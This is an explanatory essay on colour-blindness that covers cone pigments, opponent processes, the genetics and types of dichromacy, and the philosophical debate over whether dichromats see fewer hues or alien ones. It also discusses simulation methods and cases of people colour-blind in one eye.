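# Colour-blindness, differences in human colour experience, and what they show about qualia

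## Cones, opponent signals and the kinds of colour-blindness

Colour-blindness is a reduced ability to tell colours apart. Most cases are inherited, and it is far more common in men than in women. Colour-blind people usually have trouble with reds and greens, and very few see only black, white and grey. Vision scientists understand fairly well what happens in these people's eyes, but they agree much less about what a colour-blind person experiences when looking at a ripe tomato, and whether anything is missing from that experience.

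Philosophers call the felt quality of an experience, such as how red looks to the person seeing it, a quale (plural qualia). Some writers make privacy part of the definition. The lecture slides *Deficiencies and Evolution of Color Vision* (Zhu, 2024) reproduce a page by the biologists Land and Nilsson, which describes subjective colours as qualia "whose nature we cannot demonstrate to others". The neutral definition is more useful because it leaves open whether qualia are private, which evidence might settle. It also leaves open whether they are indescribable or non-physical.

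Telling two colours apart, naming them and having them look a certain way are different things, so a test of one is not automatically a test of another. Byrne and Hilbert (2010), in *How Do Things Look to the Color-Blind?*, point out that red-green colour-blind people learn the whole colour vocabulary of their language, and call tomatoes "red" and grass "green" like everyone else. The chemist John Dalton, who made the first systematic study of colour-blindness, knew a good deal of optics before he noticed anything odd about his own vision in 1792, when he happened to look at a pink geranium by candlelight. The flower looked almost sky-blue to him by day, but by candlelight it looked red, with no blue in it.

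People with ordinary vision can also name an object's colour correctly when it looks a different colour to them. Byrne and Hilbert imagine a bright blue car in an underground garage with orange lighting. The car looks bluish-black under those lamps, but regular users of the garage can tell that it is bright blue and will say so.

### Cones and colour matching

Colour vision begins with the cones, the light-sensitive cells that work in daylight. The rods serve vision in dim light and contribute little to colour. Each cone contains one of three pigments, and the three types are called S, M and L, for short, middle and long wavelengths. Kalloniatis and Luu, in *Color Perception*, put their peak sensitivities at about 440, 545 and 565 nanometres (nm) respectively. The visible spectrum runs from violet at 400 nm to red at 700. Popular accounts call them blue, green and red cones, which is misleading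 because the L cones respond best to yellowish green.

No cone can signal wavelength by itself. Its pigment determines how likely it is to absorb a photon of a given wavelength, but every photon it absorbs has the same effect. Suppose, using invented figures, that an M cone absorbs ten in every hundred photons at 530 nm and one in every hundred at 450 nm. Then 1,000 photons of the green light and 10,000 of the violet-blue light both lead to 100 absorptions, and the cone responds identically. A single receptor therefore confounds wavelength with intensity, which is called the principle of univariance (Lee, 2008, *The evolution of concepts of color vision*). Information about wavelength comes only from comparing cones of different types. For colour vision, a light therefore reduces to three numbers, its effects on the L, M and S cones.

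Colour matching follows from this. In the standard experiment an observer looks at a disc cut in half. One half shows a test light, the other a mixture of three fixed lights, the primaries, and the observer adjusts the intensities of the primaries until the halves look the same. Cone responses to a mixture add up (before the cones adapt), so the observer is in effect solving three equations. If one unit of the first primary produces responses L₁, M₁ and S₁, and likewise for the others, then the intensities a, b and c have to satisfy

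aL₁ + bL₂ + cL₃ = L  
aM₁ + bM₂ + cM₃ = M  
aS₁ + bS₂ + cS₃ = S

where L, M and S are the responses to the test light. There is always a solution, provided that no two of the primaries can match the third. Sometimes one of the intensities comes out negative, and the observer then has to add that primary to the test light instead. People who need three primaries are trichromats, and most people are. Someone with only two cone pigments has two equations to satisfy, and two primaries are enough. That person is a dichromat.

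For a long time scientists thought that three primaries could be mixed to match other colours because of the nature of light. The astronomer Tobias Mayer, who drew up a mathematical colour triangle in 1758, may have believed in three kinds of ray. In a lecture of 1801, Thomas Young suggested instead that light varies continuously and that the retina has only three kinds of receptor. In the 1850s James Clerk Maxwell supported this with careful measurements, and showed that the colour-blind people he tested needed only two colours, plus black, to match daylight.

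### Opponent channels

Hermann von Helmholtz took up Young's idea and helped to establish it. *An Opponent-Process Theory of Color Vision* (Hurvich and Jameson, 1957) describes the simple form of the Young-Helmholtz theory, in which each cone type had its own nerve fibre and its own basic sensation of red, green or blue. Every other colour was a compound of these sensations. Yellow came from equal red and green excitation, and white from all three together.

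Ewald Hering objected that the trichromatic theory does not match how colours look. Orange looks like a reddish yellow, but yellow does not look like a mixture of red and green. Red, yellow, green and blue each seem to have an unmixed form, called a unique hue. Ordinary viewing never produces a reddish green or a yellowish blue. Hering therefore proposed three processes, each with two opposite directions: red against green, yellow against blue, and white against black.

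To measure how yellow a light looks, Hurvich and Jameson had the observer add blue light of a fixed wavelength until the mixture looked neither yellow nor blue. The mixture could still look red or green, or it could look colourless. The energy of blue light needed was their measure of yellowness. They repeated this across the spectrum, used a fixed yellow to cancel blues, and did the same with red and green. For the two observers whose curves they plotted, the red-green curve crossed zero at unique blue and again at unique yellow, and the yellow-blue curve crossed zero at unique green.

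The theories fit together once each has its own stage. Three pigments absorb the light, as Young and Helmholtz thought, and nerve cells then compare the cone signals, roughly as Hering thought. Hering himself, in a remark that *The Categorisation of Non-Categorical Colours* carries as its epigraph, was willing to leave "the process of excitation" to the three-colour theory and keep "the process of sensation" for his own. In the simplest version, which ignores units and scaling, the opponent channels are

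red-green = L − M  
yellow-blue = (L + M) − S

with positive values for red and yellow and negative values for green and blue. A third channel adds L and M to give lightness.

This model is a good first approximation to how the eye codes colour but a much poorer one to how colours look. In the 1960s physiologists found cells in the retina, and in the relay between the eye and the cortex, that are excited by one part of the spectrum and inhibited by another. These cells were at first thought to carry out Hering's opponent processes, but their preferred colours do not match the unique hues, and the mismatch is notable for unique blue. Byrne and Hilbert, in *The Science of Colour and Colour Vision*, judge the simple model to be "at best a very rough approximation". Coloured afterimages, traditionally cited in support of Hering, now also count against the model. In Witzel's (2025) *The non-opponent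 nature of colour afterimages*, observers matched the afterimages of up to 72 colours around the hue circle, and the results fitted a model of adaptation in the cones and departed from opponent predictions.

Hurvich and Jameson argued for opponent processes partly by asking why colour-blind people should lose hues in pairs. Kalloniatis and Luu similarly object that the three-colour theory cannot explain why dichromats see yellow. Both arguments assume that red-green dichromats lose red and green but keep yellow and blue, which some philosophers dispute.

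### Two lights, four observers

An example with invented numbers in arbitrary units shows how much can be worked out from the cone responses alone. Suppose light A produces the responses (L, M, S) = (60, 30, 5) and light B produces (35, 30, 5).

| Observer | Missing pigment | Responses to A | Responses to B | Do A and B match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trichromat | none | 60, 30, 5 | 35, 30, 5 | no |
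| Protanope | L | 30, 5 | 30, 5 | yes |
| Deuteranope | M | 60, 5 | 35, 5 | no |
| Tritanope | S | 60, 30 | 35, 30 | no |

For the trichromat the red-green signal L − M is 30 for A and only 5 for B, so A looks much redder. The protanope has no L response, so the two lights look the same. Protanopes and deuteranopes confuse different pairs of lights. A light C with responses (60, 45, 5) would match A for the deuteranope, but the protanope could tell them apart. A dichromat also accepts every match that a trichromat makes, because two lights that agree in all three responses agree in any two of them.

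A and B are only two of the lights that the protanope confuses. Any light with M = 30 and S = 5 looks the same to the protanope, whatever its L value. In a space with axes for L, M and S, these lights lie on a line parallel to the L axis. Colour charts usually leave out intensity, so one point stands for all the lights whose three responses are in the same ratio. When brightness is adjusted to match, the protanope confuses all lights with the same ratio of M to S, which is 6 to 1 for both A and B. The lights with that ratio lie on a straight line across the chart, called a confusion line. Each ratio has its own line, and all the lines meet at the point where M and S are zero and only L is left. This is close to the point for light at 700 nm, the red end of the spectrum.

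The deuteranope's confusion lines converge on the point for a pure M response. That point lies outside the region of real colours, because every light that stimulates the M cones also stimulates other cones. A and B are on different lines for the deuteranope, because their L to S ratios are 12 to 1 and 7 to 1. Kalloniatis and Luu reproduce measurements from 1935 in which 17 confusion lines covered the chart for a protanope and 27 for a deuteranope, with each line one just noticeable step from the next. By that count, a deuteranope can distinguish more colours than a protanope.

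One confusion line passes through white. In units where white gives (40, 40, 80), both opponent signals are zero and the ratio of M to S is 1 to 2. That ratio is far higher at the long end of the spectrum and lower at the short end, so a pure spectral light somewhere in between has the same ratio as white, and a protanope sees the two as matching. The wavelength of that light is the neutral point, about 495 nm for protanopes and about 500 nm for deuteranopes, where trichromats see a blue-green. Trichromats have no neutral point, because no single wavelength produces all three cone responses in the same proportions as white.

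### The kinds of colour-blindness and their causes

Protanopes lack the L pigment and deuteranopes the M pigment. Both are red-green dichromats, who confuse many of the lights that look red, yellow and green to trichromats. Protanopes are also less sensitive to long wavelengths, so deep red light looks dim to them. Dalton's case shows how hard it can be to tell from a description which of the two conditions a person has. He believed that the fluid in his eyes was tinted, and left his eyes to science. After his death in 1844, a doctor looked through a hole cut in the back of one eye and saw no tint. Later readers of Dalton's account took him for a protanope. Fragments of the eye survived in Manchester, and genetic analysis in the 1990s showed that he lacked the M pigment.

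The genes for the L and M pigments sit next to each other on the X chromosome and are more than 98 per cent alike, according to *Diagnostic analysis of the highly complex OPN1LW/OPN1MW gene cluster*. When egg cells form, a woman's two X chromosomes line up and exchange segments, and the genes are so similar that they can easily line up wrongly. One chromosome may then end up with a single pigment gene and the other with three. A son who inherits the chromosome with a single gene is a dichromat. The exchange can also join part of one gene to part of the other. This hybrid gene produces a pigment whose peak lies between the usual L and M peaks, which usually results in anomalous trichromacy. Anomalous trichromats have three pigments, but two are unusually alike, so L − M is always small and the red-green signal is weak. In Zhu's slides, the M peak moves from 543 to about 560 nm in deuteranomaly,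 and the L peak from 566 to about 553 nm in protanomaly. The size of the shift and the loss of discrimination vary from person to person.

Most dichromats have the usual number of cones. The cones that would have contained the missing pigment contain the other one, so in a protanope both terms of L − M come from M pigment and the difference is always zero. Lee reports that a small proportion of dichromats have lost cones, and that the loss does remarkably little harm to their vision.

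About 7 per cent of men of European descent have some inherited defect of colour vision, by Byrne and Hilbert's figures, and about 2 per cent are red-green dichromats. Other sources put the total nearer 8 per cent and differ over how it divides:

| Condition (percentage of men) | Kalloniatis and Luu | Lee | Zhu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protanopia | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Deuteranopia | 1.5 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Protanomaly | 1 | 2 | 1.0 |
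| Deuteranomaly | 5 | 3 | 4.9 |

A man has only one X chromosome, so one faulty set of genes is enough to make him red-green colour-blind, whereas a woman needs two. If 8 per cent of X chromosomes carry a fault, a woman's chance of getting two is 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.64 per cent, which is the figure Lee gives. Surveys find slightly fewer, around 0.5 per cent, partly because a woman with an L fault on one chromosome and an M fault on the other still has a working gene for each pigment. Almustanyir (2025) reports in *A Global Perspective of Color Vision Deficiency* that the rates are lower in Asian and African populations. They are lower still in other Old World primates. A genetic search of more than 3,000 macaques found two colour-blind animals, both from the same troop.

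Tritanopes lack the S pigment. The gene for this pigment is on chromosome 7, and one altered copy is enough to cause the condition. Men and women are equally likely to have it, and it affects fewer than one person in 10,000. Everyone is tritanopic at the very centre of the retina, which has no S cones, so even people with ordinary vision cannot tell yellows from blues in a tiny spot that they look at directly.

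Achromats see no hues at all, usually because none of their cones work. Zhu puts their number at 20 people in a million. They depend on rods, which are easily overwhelmed by daylight and absent from the centre of the retina, so they wear dark glasses and cannot see fine detail. Damage to the visual cortex can also take away colour vision, even if the eyes are healthy. Byrne and Hilbert describe patients whose three cone types all contribute to vision, but who appear to see in shades of grey. Some of them can make out a shape that differs from its background only in wavelength, though they cannot sort or recognise hues. Their brains still use the cone signals for other purposes, so having these signals is not enough to see colour.

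### Why matches do not show how colours look

The example of lights A and B relied only on the cone responses and the assumption that two lights match for a person when they affect that person's cones in the same way. It did not depend on what the brain does with those responses, so it shows which lights look the same to a protanope but not what those lights look like to them.

Colour appearance can also change within a single trichromat while colour matches stay the same. After a person has looked at short-wavelength light for some time, the S cones become less sensitive and things look less blue. Two lights that matched beforehand still match, because they produced the same S response and the loss affects both equally. Matching experiments done before and after would therefore not detect the change in appearance.

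Colour-matching data do not show how a dichromat's colour experience compares with a trichromat's. Byrne and Hilbert observe that a green light of 510 nm could look to a dichromat the way an orange light of 620 nm looks to a trichromat. It could also look grey, or have a hue that no trichromat has ever seen, and the dichromat would make the same matches in each case.

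## Fewer colours or different colours: two views of what a dichromat sees

A dichromat's colour matches are compatible with many different colour experiences. Two proposals about what dichromats experience have dominated the debate. On the reduction view, red-green dichromats see only some of the hues that trichromats see. In the standard version, these are yellow and blue. On the alien view, red-green dichromats see hues that trichromats never see, and they don't see red, green, yellow or blue.

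The standard view, known as the reduction view, is that dichromats see only some of the colours that trichromats see. Broackes (2009), in *What do the colour-blind see?*, traces it back through 150 years of vision science, although he doubts it himself because some dichromats seem to see red and green too. Maxwell wrote in 1855 that all colours appear to the colour-blind "as if composed of blue and yellow". Hering held in 1878 that a red-green blind person sees pure red and pure green as colourless, and sees only the yellow in a mixed colour such as orange. Deane Judd of the US National Bureau of Standards reviewed the evidence in 1948 and concluded that the yellow and blue dichromats see are close to the hues that trichromats see at 575 and 470 nm. Stephen Palmer described their world in 1999 as one of blues, yellows and greys, as though the red-green dimension had gone.

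Maxwell and Helmholtz agreed with Hering that dichromats see only some of the hues trichromats see, but they disagreed about which hues are left, which the loss of one dimension of colour does not settle by itself. They thought that people without the "red" receptor have sensations of green and violet, which they have learned to call yellow and blue. This view has the odd consequence that white things look blue to such people.

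The usual statement of the alien view comes from the philosopher C. L. Hardin, who wrote that what the dichromat sees "is incommensurable with what we see". Byrne and Hilbert quote this line, though they also cite Hardin among writers who support the standard reduction view. P. M. S. Hacker defended an alien hue, claiming that rubies, emeralds and clouds all look "gred" to red-green dichromats. Byrne and Hilbert reject this version because it requires dichromats to confuse all reds, greens and greys, when they confuse only some.

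The two sides disagree only about hue. Both accept that dichromats see white, grey and black, as well as differences in lightness and saturation (how strong or pale a colour is).

### Does a dichromat see things in their true colours?

A satsuma is orange. If it looks yellow to a protanope, as the standard reduction view implies, then the protanope is wrong about its colour. The same goes for purple and turquoise things that look blue. On the alien view, the satsuma looks to have a hue that trichromats have no name for, and it might have that hue as well as being orange. The protanope would then see the satsuma correctly, and the only mistake would be to call its appearance "yellow".

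Dalton's case shows the difference. He read *Extraordinary Facts relating to the Vision of Colours* to the Manchester Literary and Philosophical Society in 1794 and published it in 1798. Its best-known report is of a pink geranium that looked sky-blue to him by day and red by candlelight. On the reduction view, the flower's daytime colour was an illusion, whereas on the alien view the flower may really have had the colour Dalton saw, and "sky-blue" was just the nearest word he knew.

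The flower probably changed colour for Dalton by candlelight because he had no M pigment and could only compare L responses with S responses. Pink petals reflect light from both ends of the spectrum, and candlelight contains little short-wavelength light, so the S response would drop and the comparison could tip from the blue side to the other side. Trichromats also compare L with M, which keeps the flower looking pink to them. According to Franklin, in *John Dalton's eyes*, other people saw no change in the flower, but Dalton's brother saw the same change he did.

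Dalton also found "two or at most three distinctions" in the sun's spectrum, where most people found six colours. Cliff (2016), in *John Dalton and colour blindness*, quotes his remark that a laurel leaf was a good match for a stick of red sealing wax. Green woollen table-cloth looked a dull, dark, brownish red to him.

A DNA test in 1995 showed that Dalton had no M pigment, which explains such matches. BioWorld reported at the time that a British team had used primers specific to the L and M pigment genes to amplify DNA from slivers of his dried retina. Without M pigment, a laurel leaf and red wax could look alike to him if they differed mainly in their effect on M cones. But the test cannot show whether both looked green, red, yellow or some other hue to him.

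### Similarity judgements and colour words

Researchers can learn more by asking people which colours look alike. In the Farnsworth test, a person arranges 15 coloured caps in order, starting from a reference cap. Red-green dichromats mix red caps in among green ones, but roughly keep to the order from yellow to blue. Shepard and Cooper, whose 1992 experiment Byrne and Hilbert describe, asked people to rank pairs of colours by similarity. They computed a map for each group, with colours placed further apart the less alike people judged them. The trichromats' map was the familiar colour circle, while the map for people with strong red-green deficiencies was close to a straight line.

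A line suggests two opposite hues, one towards each end. If they are hues that trichromats know, they must be yellow and blue. But the map shows only distances. Suppose a dichromat saw one alien hue wherever the reduction view puts yellow and another wherever it puts blue. The dichromat would arrange the caps in the same order and produce the same map.

Colour words are even less informative, because dichromats have spent their lives learning to talk like the trichromats around them. In a 1978 study by Jameson and Hurvich, dichromats gave the Farnsworth caps much the same names as trichromats did, and one deuteranope's names were just like a trichromat's. In 2006 Bonnardel asked people to sort 140 coloured chips under eight colour names, and two deuteranopes agreed with a typical trichromat's classification on 66 and 72 per cent of them. When Shepard and Cooper repeated their experiment with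 colour names alone, their colour-blind subjects produced a circle much like the trichromats'. Dalton's colour words would suggest that his colour vision was nearly normal, and he was 26 before he noticed otherwise.

A dichromat who knows about the condition can try to set this habit aside. William Pole, a professor of civil engineering, tried this in 1859 with the chemist Michel Chevreul's circle of 72 hues. Going round from red towards blue, he saw yellow fade into a dark grey, followed by blue, a neutral grey near green, and yellow again. Dalton described his own case similarly: "My yellow comprehends the red, orange, yellow and green of others".

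These reports fit the standard reduction view, but they are few and other dichromats disagree. Byrne and Hilbert showed the circle to a colleague with red-green dichromacy or something close to it. He said he was guessing all the way round, called the green at the top "reddish", and was more confident that the red at the bottom was red. A deeper difficulty is that Pole would naturally call the hue he saw in both lemons and satsumas "yellow", whatever it looked like to him, because lemons were among its best examples.

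### What the opponent-process argument assumes

The opponent-process theory seems to justify Pole's choice of words. Byrne and Hilbert set out the argument from that theory to the standard reduction view as follows:

1. A red-green dichromat has no working red-green channel, so all the person's information about hue comes from a yellow-blue channel that is essentially normal.
2. That channel leans towards yellow, leans towards blue, or is in balance.
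3. When the channel leans towards yellow, it carries the information that the object is yellow. When it leans towards blue, it carries the information that the object is blue, and when it is in balance, that the object has neither hue.
4. So things look yellow, blue or colourless to a red-green dichromat.

The claim that the red-green channel does nothing in dichromats could be wrong, because the channel might develop in everyone, whichever cones they have. If its output were stuck on the red or green side, protanopes might see yellow-green and blue-green, and deuteranopes orange and purple. If the visual system had reset it to neutral, a satsuma would look pure yellow, as the standard view implies. Byrne and Hilbert reply that the visual system generally ignores unchanging signals. They add that mice and adult squirrel monkeys acquire trichromatic vision when they gain a third cone pigment,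 which suggests that opponent channels form partly in response to the cones. The monkey result gives less support than it seems to, because the adults became trichromats as soon as the new pigment appeared, so the nerve cells that compare cone signals may already have been there.

The yellow-blue channel may not be normal either. Brettel, Viénot and Mollon's *Computerized simulation of color appearance for dichromats* (1997) cites a study in which protanopes and deuteranopes, as a group, needed larger differences than trichromats to tell colours apart along the dimension that depends on the S cones.

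The second premise is trivially true of any signal that can be positive, negative or zero, but applying it here requires a channel whose zero point marks the border between yellow and blue. The cells that physiologists have found do not match the unique hues, and Mollon and Jordan (1997), in *On the Nature of Unique Hues*, call the special status of these hues "one of the central mysteries of colour science".

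Byrne and Hilbert's own objection is to the third premise. When a trichromat looks at a satsuma, the red-green channel responds in the red direction and the yellow-blue channel in the yellow direction. If the channels carried the information that the satsuma is red and that it is yellow, the trichromat would see it as both, but an orange satsuma is neither. Appealing to degrees of redness and yellowness does not save the premise. If having some degree of yellowness means being yellow, the same objection applies, and if it doesn't, the premise is false anyway.

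This objection assumes that the brain combines the two signals by adding the information in one to the information in the other. It might instead interpret them jointly, so that the pair stands for orange and neither signal means anything alone. The third premise would still fail, but nobody could work out from a trichromat's vision what a yellow-blue signal on its own looks like to a dichromat.

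### Two arguments for the alien view

Byrne and Hilbert also examine two arguments for the alien view, and reject both. The first starts from the nature of the hues:

1. It is part of the nature of unique yellow that it is more like orange than like green.
2. Anyone who can see unique yellow is in a position to know its nature.
3. If unique yellow and unique blue are the only hues that a person sees, that person has no way to know that unique yellow is more like orange than like green.
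4. So nobody sees only unique yellow and unique blue, and red-green dichromats must see other hues.

Most philosophers who have written about colour accept some form of the first premise. One possible objection is that trichromats differ slightly in which colours they find more alike, so it is not obvious whose judgements of similarity reflect the nature of a hue. Byrne and Hilbert worry instead that if unique yellow's similarities to all the other colours are part of its nature, and the same holds for grey, the argument would also prove that dichromats cannot see grey.

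The second premise comes from Revelation, the thesis that seeing a colour fully reveals its nature, which the philosopher Mark Johnston discussed in 1992. Byrne and Hilbert think this is far too strong. If colours are physical properties, such as ways of reflecting light, then being physical is part of their nature, and nobody learns that just by seeing them. Johnston meant that a wide range of colour experiences reveals a colour's nature, and a dichromat does not have that range.

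Anyone who accepts the second premise has no reason left to believe the third. The third is plausible on its own because seeing a yellow patch doesn't seem to reveal that orange is similar to yellow, but the second premise implies that it does.

The second argument relies on the fact that colours exclude one another. People who see unique yellow and orange can tell from experience alone that nothing is both at once.

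1. The best explanation is that vision represents unique yellow as yellow with no red or green in it, and orange as roughly equal parts of red and yellow.
2. So anyone who sees unique yellow has the information that rules out orange.
3. Someone who sees only unique yellow and unique blue could not know from experience that unique yellow rules out orange.
4. So red-green dichromats, who supposedly see only those two hues, must see others.

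The proposed explanation fits trichromats, whose vision has to distinguish yellow from orange. A dichromat's vision doesn't have to, so it might represent yellow without representing the absence of red. Even if the explanation holds for everyone, the argument fails in the same way as the argument from the nature of the hues. If seeing unique yellow supplies the information that rules out orange, it does so for dichromats too, and the third premise is false. If the dichromat's experience clearly lacks that information, the explanation is wrong.

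### Yellowish instead of yellow

Byrne and Hilbert therefore return to the reduction view and its problem with error. They think some of a dichromat's errors are harmless. One protanope asked a lady in church whom she was mourning, because her crimson velvet bonnet looked black to him. Two cone types are, as one would expect, worse than three at detecting black and white, and trichromats occasionally make similar mistakes. Mistakes about hue are harder to accept, because almost no natural object is exactly unique yellow or unique blue. Most mammals are dichromats, so the standard view implies that most mammals misperceive the hue of nearly every coloured thing they see.

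Their solution is to revise the account of what the yellow-blue channel signals. In a trichromat, the channel leans towards yellow for every hue with any yellow in it, from yellowish red through orange and yellow to yellowish green. They take this to signal that the object is yellowish, which covers all these hues, and a lean towards blue to signal that it is bluish. A red-green dichromat sees the satsuma as yellowish, which it is, so there is no mistake. Similarly, someone who sees a distant figure as a person, but cannot tell whether it is a man or a woman, has not made a mistake if it turns out to be a woman.

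They make the idea more exact by treating hue as four quantities: reddishness, yellowishness, greenishness and bluishness. Each comes in degrees, like length. Suppose a satsuma looks 40 per cent reddish and 60 per cent yellowish to a trichromat. A protanope's vision represents only yellowishness and bluishness, so yellowishness makes up all of the hue it represents. This is different from seeing unique yellow, which would mean seeing the satsuma as having no reddishness.

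In this form the reduction view is also a kind of alien view, as Byrne and Hilbert point out. Trichromats see that things are yellowish only by seeing them as orange, yellow or some other more specific hue. Dichromats see yellowishness without seeing any of these specific hues, and they do not see unique yellow or unique blue.

The amendment does not remove every error. Dalton's geranium looked blue to him in daylight but not at all blue by candlelight, while other people saw no change in its colour. Nothing is both bluish and yellowish, so if it looked yellowish to him by candlelight, one of the two appearances was wrong. A protanope will also make mistakes near the neutral point at 495 nm, where a light of slightly longer wavelength falls on the yellowish side for the protanope but still looks bluish green to trichromats.

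A critic could also object that nothing can look merely yellowish, just as nobody can draw a triangle without giving it particular angles. Byrne and Hilbert can answer that this confuses an experience with a picture, since an experience may represent something without representing all its details. But their chapter deals with the colours that objects look to have, and explicitly leaves aside what it is like to be colour-blind. It doesn't explain how seeing yellowishness alone would feel, except to say that trichromats never see it that way. Their main conclusion, that dichromats see yellowishness and bluishness, is also conditional on dichromatic vision being a reduction of trichromatic vision.

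### How "what the colour-blind see" pictures are computed

Many websites offer pictures that show trichromats how a scene looks to a dichromat. *What do colour-blind people see?* (Viénot, Brettel, Ott and colleagues, 1995) presented such pictures of flowers in *Nature*, and Brettel and colleagues published the full method two years later.

The program first converts each point of the image into cone responses (L, M, S). For a protanope it keeps M and S and replaces L with a new value, L′. This moves the point along a confusion line in the space of cone responses, so a protanope cannot see the change. The program chooses L′ so that the new point lies on a surface made of two flat halves joined along the line from black to white. One half passes through a yellow of 575 nm and the other through a blue of 475 nm.

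If white has the responses (Lₑ, Mₑ, Sₑ) and the yellow or blue has (Lₐ, Mₐ, Sₐ), then each half of the surface satisfies aL + bM + cS = 0, where

a = MₑSₐ − SₑMₐ  
b = SₑLₐ − LₑSₐ  
c = LₑMₐ − MₑLₐ

For a protanope the new value is therefore

L′ = −(bM + cS) / a

For deuteranopes, the program keeps L and S and replaces M with M′ = −(aL + cS) / b. For protanopes, it uses the yellow half when the ratio of S to M is lower than it is for white, and the blue half otherwise. For deuteranopes, it makes the same choice using the ratio of S to L.

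In the previous section's invented example, white was (40, 40, 80), light A was (60, 30, 5) and light B was (35, 30, 5). If the yellow is (50, 50, 2), which has no red-green signal, then a is −3,920, b is 3,920 and c is 0, so L′ equals M. Both lights become (30, 30, 5) in the protanope's picture, a yellow with no red in it. For the deuteranope, M′ equals L, so light A becomes (60, 60, 5), a much brighter yellow. In Brettel and colleagues' pictures, small red squares likewise come out dark in the protanope's version and light in the deuteranope's.

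Real cone responses give slightly more complicated formulas. In Horizon Lab's *Understanding and Modeling Color Blindness*, L′ is about 1.12M − 0.09S on the yellow side and 1.16M − 0.12S on the blue side. For deep violet lights, at around 435 nm, L′ is negative, which is impossible for a cone. Byrne and Hilbert find that the same violets are a problem for the reduction view, since no pure blue that trichromats see lies on the same confusion lines. They suggest that protanopes see these lights as a blue more saturated than any that trichromats see.

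The program's choice of surface depends on the reduction view. Moving a colour along its confusion line works on either view, because the dichromat cannot tell the difference. But each confusion line contains many colours that look different to trichromats, and the program has to pick one as the colour the dichromat sees. It can pick correctly only if some colours look the same to both groups. Brettel and colleagues say they treat dichromatic vision as a reduction of trichromatic vision. They assume that whites and greys look the same to both groups, and they take the yellow and the blue from reports by people with one dichromatic eye. On the alien view, no yellow or blue looks the same to both groups, so there is no correct surface to choose.

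Brettel and colleagues tested the method on one protanope and one deuteranope, using a mosaic of coloured squares. Each man accepted the version made for his own condition as a match for the original, even after inspecting every square, and could tell the other versions from the original. This confirms that the method correctly predicts which colours dichromats confuse, but not that it shows the hues they see, because, as Brettel and colleagues acknowledge, infinitely many other pictures would pass the same test.

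Funt and Zhu (2018) in effect made some of these other pictures. They trained a neural network to predict the missing M response from L and S, and it produced images that look like ordinary full-colour photographs. A deuteranope should find these images just as hard to tell from the originals as Brettel and colleagues' versions, because both keep the L and S responses. To a trichromat, however, Brettel and colleagues' versions look yellow and blue, while Funt and Zhu's look normal.

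The photograph in Cliff's article of Dalton's sealing wax beside a laurel leaf is even less reliable. It was an attempt to show, with a photographic filter, how the wax and leaf looked to Dalton. Brettel and colleagues explain that filters give inaccurate results because the sensitivities of the cones overlap, so removing part of the spectrum is not the same as removing one type of cone.

### Boynton's doubt

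In his 1979 textbook *Human Color Vision*, the vision scientist Robert Boynton discussed what red-green defective observers really see and concluded that the question "probably can never be fully resolved". Brettel and colleagues also accept that nobody can be certain of another person's sensations, but they think their pictures are useful for showing how much colour information a dichromat has left.

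Judd, whose 1948 paper opens with the same problem, thought it applied to everyone, because strictly speaking nobody can know whether red looks the same to two people with normal vision. He argued that their responses are so similar that their experiences probably are too, and that the same kind of reasoning could reveal what colour-blind people see. The argument is weaker for dichromats, because their responses differ from a trichromat's in the respect that matters. Judd therefore gave most weight to people born with one normal eye and one dichromatic eye, who can compare the two kinds of vision.

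## People who are colour-blind in one eye

A few people have dichromatic vision in one eye and something close to ordinary vision in the other. Such a person seems able to settle what a dichromat sees. They can look at a light with the colour-blind eye and pick the light that looks the same to the trichromatic eye. If a red light seen with the colour-blind eye matches a yellow light of 575 nm seen with the other, trichromats can look at that yellow light and see how the red one looked. Their colour words are also easier to trust than Dalton's or Pole's, because the person learned what "yellow" looks like through a trichromatic eye.

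On the standard reduction view, every light shown to the colour-blind eye should match some yellow, blue or colourless light shown to the other eye. On the alien view, a light that looks coloured through the colour-blind eye should match nothing the person sees through the other eye.

### Von Hippel and Holmgren's subject

In 1880 the German eye doctor Arthur von Hippel described a 17-year-old whose right eye was red-green colour-blind and whose left eye seemed normal. The right eye also had a bad squint, which several operations had failed to correct. Von Hippel showed this eye narrow bands of the spectrum, one at a time, and the young man called every band either yellow or blue. He also said that rings on a spinning disc looked red and green to his left eye but yellow and blue to his right.

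The Swedish physiologist Frithiof Holmgren examined the same person using dyed wools. He agreed with von Hippel that the person saw only two hues with the colour-blind eye, but disagreed about which ones. Von Hippel matched them to light of 589 nm, a slightly orange yellow, and to a blue of 450 to 460 nm. Holmgren called them a greenish yellow and an indigo-violet. Each man's answer suited his theory, since von Hippel followed Hering, and Holmgren followed Helmholtz, who expected green and violet.

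Judd (1948), in *Color Perceptions of Deuteranopic and Protanopic Observers*, called the case a blow to the original three-colour theory, because at least one person saw yellow and blue with a red-green blind eye. Holmgren kept to his theory and offered 400 crowns to anyone who could bring him a person who was "green-blind" in one eye.

Broackes re-examined von Hippel's report and doubts that the young man saw only two hues. When he looked at the whole spectrum at once with his right eye, he named red, "yellow or green", and blue. Von Hippel also showed him 30 strongly coloured samples, one at a time and in mixed order. The young man called the oranges and some of the greens yellow, but he never called a green sample red or a red one green. He described a neutral grey as light green. Broackes suggests that the young man's visual system may have been filling in colours for which it had poor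 information, sometimes wrongly. The young man knew from his left eye what "red" and "green" mean, so his use of these words is some evidence of what he saw with his right, although he may have worked out some of the names from lightness or other cues.

### Judd's yellow and blue

Judd listed 37 people from 40 articles who had defective colour vision in one eye. Most of them had the wrong kind of defect or had given no useful description of hues. The remaining ten reports, on eight people, were the main basis for his yellow of 575 nm and blue of 470 nm.

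He found support in people with normal colour vision. Between about 20 and 50 degrees from the centre of gaze, they see yellow and blue much as they do at the centre but can hardly tell red from green. An orange light therefore looks less reddish as it moves outwards. In 1889 Carl von Hess looked for lights that kept the same hue wherever they fell on his retina, and found a yellow at 574.5 nm and a blue at 471 nm. Three later investigators put the yellow at 567 to 570 nm and the blue at 460 to 466 nm. These measurements are difficult, though, and one investigator's three observers differed by as much as 40 nm.

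Broackes thinks that Judd made the reports look far more uniform than they are. Three of the eight people had lost colour vision through injury or disease, which need not resemble being born without a cone pigment. Another was a train driver with dichromatic vision only at the centre of each eye. Judd's table lists the hues the driver saw as yellow and blue, but Wilibald Nagel's original article does not mention blue. In 1911 Samuel Hayes studied a woman with one defective eye. He wrote that she saw green with it as well as yellow and blue, and concluded that the two-hue view was wrong. Judd reclassified her as an anomalous trichromat because she needed much more red than normal when matching yellow. If he was right, her case shows little about what dichromats see.

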